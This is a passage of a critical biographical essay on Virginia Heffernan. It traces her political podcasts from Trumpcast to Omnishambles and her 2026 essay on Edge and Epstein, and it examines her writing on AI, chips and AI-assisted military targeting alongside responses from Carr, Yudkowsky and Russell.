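Slate's episode listings show that Heffernan joined the show in stages. The first host was Jacob Weisberg, the Slate editor who had made her a television critic. In November 2016, as Trump was choosing his first appointees, she guest-hosted a discussion of Steve Bannon and Michael Flynn with the columnist Jonathan Chait. The following spring, the Tribeca Film Festival's *Tribeca Talks* billed Weisberg as host of a live show on Trump's first hundred days, with "author Virginia Heffernan" as one of his panelists. She stood in when he was away, according to a speaker's biography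 from Politicon. By the Kavanaugh hearings of September 2018, both were hosting episodes, and a festival program from that month lists them as co-hosts. October 2018 is therefore more likely to be when she took over as the main host than when she started. She later shared the show with the journalist León Krauze.

The hosts set out to ask reporters, historians, psychiatrists and other experts "who this man is and why this is happening," in the words of Slate's *Trumpcast* page. According to Meyer, the show was also meant to keep Trump's conduct from starting to seem normal.

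*Trumpcast* was very different from her earlier criticism. As a critic she had worked mostly alone, and she had blamed herself when she couldn't see why something was interesting. On the show she questioned people who knew things she didn't, often about law or money. One guest, the law professor Asli Bâli, described what had happened to Muslim communities under NSEERS, a registration system for foreign visitors that the government set up after September 11. Another, Anthony Cormier of BuzzFeed, had traced suspicious payments that followed the Trump campaign's 2016 meeting with a Russian lawyer at Trump Tower. The hosts wanted to explain Trump, but they had already judged him and weren't looking for the kind of hidden merit that Heffernan had often found in YouTube and prime-time soap operas.

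She also needed facts in a way that she had denied in 2013, when she told Zimmer that everybody believes a mixture of magic and facts. For Slate's *Lies, Pardons, and Bringing Trump to Heel* (2017), she interviewed the Dartmouth political scientist Brendan Nyhan about Trump's lies, some of which Trump had just told Times reporters. It is hard to see how, on her 2013 view, she could have objected to a president for preferring the livelier story.

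*Trumpcast* ended on January 30, 2021. The last episode's guest was Jay Rosen, a journalism professor at New York University who had argued that the press had finally found its voice. Dan Kennedy, who had compared Heffernan's book to randomly browsing the web, called her "wise, witty and profane" in *'Trumpcast' draws to a close* and thought the show might be the only thing he'd miss about the Trump era.

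### The later podcasts

That April she started *After Trump* with Lawfare, a site about law and national security. The first episode was called "Follow the Money."

In the fall of 2021 Heffernan turned from Trump to culture with her show *This Is Critical*. Meyer reports that she had come to think the left was so busy answering the right that it had given up most of the cultural conversation to hosts like Joe Rogan, Ben Shapiro and Jordan Peterson, who talked about martial arts, music and all-meat diets. So she talked about culture too, interviewing guests on the militant history of yoga, the Miss America pageant, the removal of body hair, and archaeological finds that put people in the Americas earlier than scholars had thought. She was applying the old rule that anything can reward attention, now for a political reason. Meyer liked the show but found it uneven, with Heffernan livelier when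 she discussed freedom and care with the writer Maggie Nelson than when she interviewed a researcher on ketamine therapy and mostly let the expert lecture.

By October 2025, with Trump in office again, she was hosting *What Rough Beast* with Stephen Metcalf of Slate's *Culture Gabfest*. The title comes from Yeats's "The Second Coming," which she had also used to open her 2009 column on people leaving Facebook. Heffernan and Metcalf called the show a "spiritual successor to Trumpcast," but said they would look for imaginative responses, under the 1968 slogan "all power to the imagination," rather than concentrate on opposing Trump or on "trusting institutions."

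The episodes only partly fit that plan. A conversation with Kristianna Smith, a theater artist and educator, fits it because it is about how people learn to imagine only what they would settle for. But the hosts also talked to Fred Kaplan, Slate's national security columnist, about Trump's foreign policy and illegal orders, which would have suited *Trumpcast*. In October they replayed a 2017 interview with Mark Bray, a historian of anti-fascism who had since moved to Spain because of death threats.

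One guest that November was Cy Canterel, a media theorist and technologist from New Orleans who calls herself a "feral scholar." In 2026 she became Heffernan's co-host on *Omnishambles*, which took over the feed. They describe themselves on the show as "two slightly deranged scholars" who untangle one knotty problem at a time. The listing goes back to January 30, but the hosts introduce an episode from March or later as the first. They may have renamed the earlier episodes, since the podcast is called *Magic + Loss* in the author's note from February.

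*Omnishambles* has fewer politicians in it and draws more on the hosts' reading. In what they count as the first episode, the hosts took the idea of the "desk killer," an official who causes deaths by paperwork, from writers on Nazi Germany including Hannah Arendt and Gitta Sereny. They applied it to the young entrepreneur whom the Trump administration had told to dismantle the U.S. Institute of Peace. In another episode, the filmmaker Giorgio Angelini explained how Pepe the Frog went from indie comic character to hate symbol.

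### Her position in 2026

Her longest recent political essay, *The billionaires' eugenics project*, appeared in February 2026 in the Nerve, a site founded by former Guardian and Observer journalists. In it, Heffernan describes finding her name in the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It was there because Brockman, once her agent for writing on technology, had copied Epstein into mass emails to members of Edge. She argues that Epstein's money helped turn Edge into a club where billionaires paid for theories that flattered them, and that its few women members never got near the dinners.

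She knows about the second point firsthand. Her conclusion, that the would-be intellectuals around Epstein arrived at "nothing less than the ideology of Mein Kampf," goes well beyond her evidence. She quotes a handful of men, and one of the quotations is a list of provocative questions. By her own account, Edge's members also included the novelist Ian McEwan and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

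The essay also contains a mistake like the one she made in 2013. Epstein had boasted of an interest in "genetic algorithms," and Heffernan, inferring the meaning from the name, explains these as "systems theory crossed with race science." They are an ordinary programming technique. A computer generates many possible solutions to a problem, such as a delivery route, scores them, combines and slightly alters the best ones, and repeats. The "genes" are strings of symbols.

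The Nerve's author note describes her as a journalist and critic who writes regularly for The New Republic, and mentions no staff job. The magazine's reviewer had earlier written that the art of *Magic and Loss* was in its prose. She also writes *Magic + Loss*, the Substack newsletter that carried *What Rough Beast*, where she depends on paying subscribers rather than an editor.

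## How did she come to write about AI, and what has she said?

In January 2015 John Brockman, then Heffernan's agent, asked the members of Edge what they thought about machines that think. Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) has 186 responses, averaging about 700 words. Heffernan's is a single paragraph of about 160 words.

Brockman's prompt was about danger, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race. He also told contributors to put away the science fiction and answer "this time with rigor." Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, complained that most people form an opinion on the subject too quickly. Heffernan did not address superintelligence and started with the verb "think."

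### Letting machines do the worrying

In her Edge answer, Heffernan writes that letting machines do our thinking "sounds like heaven." She describes thinking as "almost always a way of being careful," of resenting the past and fearing the future in "maddeningly redundant internal language." She considers it optional, equates it with suffering, and says too many people do too much of it. Without it, they could "play, rest, write and whittle," and she believes that the actions that really heal the world come from absorbing states like these. She would be sorry, though, to see machines take over people's odd habits, such as "making interesting mistakes," brooding on eternal truths, and whittling to please the gods.

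Everything depends on that definition. She is describing something close to what psychologists call rumination, going over the same worry without getting anywhere, and few people would mind losing that. But working out a proof is thinking too, and so is revising a sentence. Heffernan even keeps some thinking for people, since it is hard to brood on the verities, or to write, without it. (Language models have since made writing one of the easiest things on her list to hand over.)

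She was plainly having fun rather than proposing a policy. She uses words like "heaven" and "footloose" and mentions whittling twice. But she seems to mean the claim behind the joke, that much of what educated people call thinking is anxiety that does nobody any good.

Her examples of questions that machines could handle for us are whether private or public school is "right" for her children, whether intervention in Syria is "appropriate," and whether germs or solitude are "worse" for a body. The quotation marks are hers, like the ones around "believe" in her creationism column, and they suggest she doubts that these questions have answers. She wants machines to "perseverate" on them, a clinical word for repeating something long after it has stopped being useful, so, read strictly, she would leave only the fretting to machines and still make the decisions herself.

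That doesn't quite work, because a parent stops worrying about schools only once somebody has settled the question, so a machine's answer brings relief only if it counts. When Heffernan wrote, American aircraft had been bombing Islamic State targets in Syria for about four months. Most readers of Edge probably couldn't change anything by lying awake over it, but the president and Congress could. If a machine took over the question from them, power would pass to whoever had told it what an appropriate war looks like.

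Five years later, nearly every government in the world had to choose between germs and solitude, which looks like the least serious of her examples. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but not how many months of loneliness that was worth. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that by November 2026 the heads of AI companies were arguing in public over whether people should ever hand such decisions to AI.

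### Carr and the computer scientists

Nicholas Carr, whose ideas about attention Heffernan had attacked in 2010, answered the same question on Rough Type. He agreed with her that machines don't fret. Computers calculate without "distraction or fatigue, doubt or emotion," he wrote, which makes them excellent aids but risky replacements for people. On August 1, 2012, the Wall Street firm Knight Capital switched on a buggy new automated trading program. Programmers needed 45 minutes to find and fix the fault, and by then the software had made more than four million deals, run up $7 billion in mistaken trades and nearly bankrupted the company. Carr concluded that people know how to make machines think, but not "how to make them thoughtful."

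This is a strong reply to Heffernan, though Carr wasn't addressing her. A human trader would have become nervous within minutes and stopped. The hypervigilance she wants to be rid of is often what makes a person check.

Carr also asked who gains. He argued that companies hide how their algorithms work from the people affected by them, which leaves those people open to surveillance and manipulation. Heffernan had written about Facebook's handling of private posts, but her answer doesn't mention who would own the machines. Carr was also confident that machines weren't about to surpass people intellectually, a view that has aged much worse than his worry about trading software.

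The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI, posted a guide to the collection that November, when it was already a 541-page book. The guide, *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), contains excerpts from 32 essays by computer scientists and software engineers, so it includes neither Heffernan nor Carr. In a note, MIRI acknowledged that other disciplines matter too, and listed psychology, neuroscience, mathematics, physics, economics and sociology, but none of the humanities.

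Several of the excerpts still bear on her examples. Peter Norvig of Google wrote that he had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about news from the Middle East without finding a solution. He was pretty sure that a mind a thousand times faster would also have failed. Heffernan and Norvig both write about this helplessness with humor, but if Norvig is right, handing Syria to a machine would speed up the worrying without producing a solution.

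Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, explained part of the difficulty by starting with David Hume's 1739 observation that philosophers slide from how the world is to how it ought to be. In Yudkowsky's terms, a mind has both beliefs about the world and a utility function, which ranks outcomes from better to worse and contains information that the beliefs don't. One mind might prefer a civilization of happy, varied intelligences to a universe of paperclips, while another could know the same facts and have the opposite preference. A machine could therefore predict exactly how many people would die under each policy in Syria and still be unable to call one of them appropriate unless it also had a ranking of outcomes.

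In another essay that MIRI excerpted, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained that people in his field had left that ranking to others. He wanted research on how machines could learn human values. Dirk Helbing, another contributor, went further than Heffernan and seriously suggested that it might be better to let machines evolve "their own, superior ethics."

Heffernan had noticed the same difficulty. She called these questions "value-laden" and found them tedious partly for that reason, whereas Russell and Yudkowsky saw it as the reason to be careful about handing them over.

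### Chips

In May 2023 Wired published Heffernan's *I Saw the Face of God in a Chip Factory*, a report on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, including those used to train AI models. She arrives in Taiwan "brooding morbidly on the fate of democracy" and calls the trip a pilgrimage to the "Sacred Mountain of Protection," an industrial park in the coastal city of Hsinchu. The nickname comes from the belief that the chip industry keeps the island safe. She is joking when she treats the park as a shrine, but she takes the danger to democracy seriously. The reverence in the title is close to what she had felt about the internet.

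That September she wrote about chips again in her newsletter. In *Microchips Turn Sand Into Mind*, Heffernan (2023) compares the chip to a snack and its transistors to the toppings, "supercharged pimentos and capers." According to the subtitle, microchips, like Stanford and the Third Reich, were "the brainchild of an eugenicist." She almost certainly means William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later campaigned for eugenics. But Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, not Shockley, invented the microchip, working separately in 1958 and 1959, and Noyce had already left Shockley's company by then. Shockley's opinions about heredity also have no bearing on how a transistor works.

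### What she now thinks of Edge

Heffernan's February 2026 essay about Edge, published in the Nerve, is also about eugenics. She recalls that Brockman described Edge to her as an intellectual salon, and that its members' biographies were full of Booker and Nobel prizes. "Who was I to say no?" she asks. She adds that she might have hesitated if she had read the member list more closely. On *Omnishambles* that month, Heffernan and Canterel discussed why smart women had joined and what they had lost by joining. For Heffernan, leaving felt like finally being able to breathe.

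Her main intellectual criticism of Edge is that it held the humanities in contempt. She writes that Brockman founded it to promote technological ideas and to oppose what he called the "sleepy wisdom" of the humanities. She thinks this let insecure men dismiss feminism, postcolonial theory and queer studies "without even opening a book." She connects the contempt to Epstein's money, and says he gave as much as $20 million a year to male academics who shared his ideology.

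Only about one in six of the people who answered the 2015 question was a woman, so Heffernan's phrase "overwhelmingly male" is fair. Her account of the group's attitude to the humanities is harder to square with the list of contributors, because Brockman also invited a classicist, a playwright, a few novelists, the musician Brian Eno and Heffernan herself. He asked them whether machines had feelings and whether people and AIs would include each other in their "circles of empathy," questions a novelist might well have something to say about. The invitations suggest that the group had more than contempt for the humanities, though being asked to write a paragraph for a website is weak evidence of respect.

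The essay has little to do with AI directly, and Heffernan doesn't return in it to her own answer about thinking machines. It also doesn't weaken the arguments about AI that other people published on Edge, since who paid for the dinners has no bearing on whether Russell was right about utility functions. Who paid might help explain whose arguments reached the public, because Brockman was a literary agent as well as a host, and Heffernan has a better case on that point.

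A few months earlier, in *Could Jeffrey Epstein Read?*, Heffernan (2025) asked what passed for thinking in Epstein's circle. She examines an email titled "radical breakthrough" that Epstein sent to himself in January 2018, apparently a list of his 25 most brilliant ideas. One concerned "a mental object ie mobject." She calls the email a "dialogue of Self and Soul," again borrowing from Yeats, and then calls it bafflegab. Her reading of the email is hard to fault, but she also says that such gibberish "set the standard for what counted as thought for decades," which one bad email can't show. Heffernan, who had called thinking optional ten years earlier, was now angry at how badly influential people had done it.

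### Desk killers and targeting software

Heffernan has engaged more closely with the uses of AI through *Omnishambles*. Canterel supplied much of the material for two relevant episodes from April 2026, so they are better evidence of her interests than of her conclusions.

The April 7 episode, on the "desk killer," began as a post on Canterel's Substack. In it, Heffernan and Canterel argue that Silicon Valley has produced both the conditions for such officials and "an explicit ideology that celebrates them." The young entrepreneur they discuss had no experience of government or diplomacy and, by their summary of his deposition, relied on nothing but his own judgment. The episode is about the culture of the technology industry, not AI. One man's deposition is thin evidence of an ideology, though this kind of confidence is easy to find in the industry.

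Their sources include Hannah Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem* and *The Life of the Mind*. Arendt's view is very different from "thinking is optional." Struck by Adolf Eichmann's thoughtlessness, she opened the later book by wondering whether thinking itself might help keep people from doing evil.

The April 20 episode is called "If AI-Enabled Weapons Are So Smart, Why Do They Keep Hitting Schools?" Canterel takes Heffernan through the history of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system. They start with the three strikes that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, while it was in session. By their figures, 175 to 180 people died, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, and the United States eventually confirmed that it had hit the site.

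Canterel traces Maven to Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer in Afghanistan in 2001. The show's notes say he had only Microsoft Office and Google Earth to work with, though Google Earth didn't come out until 2005. His long effort to improve on these tools led to a system that came to have the data company Palantir as its backbone. The aim was to shorten the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The hosts say adding large language models to Maven raised its capacity from 20 targets a day to 5,000. One person checking targets around the clock would have 72 minutes for each at the old rate and about 17 seconds at the new one. The Pentagon can assign more people, but the hosts say it instead cut the teams that worked to prevent civilian harm and dismissed military lawyers, leaving fewer people to check "whether a school was still a school."

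If nobody was checking, a slower system working from the same information might have hit the same building, which complicates the title. Blaming AI for Minab would require showing that Maven picked out the school, or that its speed kept someone from catching the mistake. The hosts' claims about how widely armed forces now use such systems are better supported. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) treats AI-supported targeting as becoming the norm and notes that NATO has also acquired a version of Maven.

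An article on Lawfare, the site with which Heffernan made *After Trump*, describes the risk of "moral offloading," in which an operator's qualms ease because a machine has taken over a hard ethical decision. Heffernan had looked forward to nearly the same relief in 2015, when she wanted machines to deal with Syria. The article also describes a test in which eight Marines got past a system trained to recognize Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree. The article concludes that careful design can reduce most of these problems if institutions use AI only where it is appropriate, which is a more moderate position than the podcast's title.

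### "An insatiable demand for intelligence"

Heffernan's recent writing is about how the AI industry talks. *An Insatiable Demand for Intelligence* (Heffernan, 2026), published on December 1, discusses what she calls the catchphrase of the current technology bubble, that the world has an insatiable demand for intelligence. She observes that people used to have insatiable demands for food, sex, money and love, and writes, "So now it's intelligence." She doesn't seem to have taken a public position on whether advanced AI could endanger humanity or how governments should regulate it, though she may have done so in writing for paying subscribers.

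She thinks this sounds like wishful thinking by an "ever-wishful" industry, but proposes to take it seriously for a moment by looking at it through American Romanticism. Bubbles, she writes, are a Romantic phenomenon, full of "soaring acts of the imagination commonly known as lies." The joke is good, but the accusation is serious, and the history of Romanticism can't settle whether the demand is real. That depends on what people buy and keep using. She is more persuasive about the wording. When a company talks about demand for its software, people ask about sales, but calling the same product "intelligence" makes it sound like something nobody could have enough of.

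The post opens with a Florentine painting from about 1500 of Daphne fleeing Apollo. In Ovid's version, Apollo is the insatiable one, and Daphne escapes him by turning into a tree.
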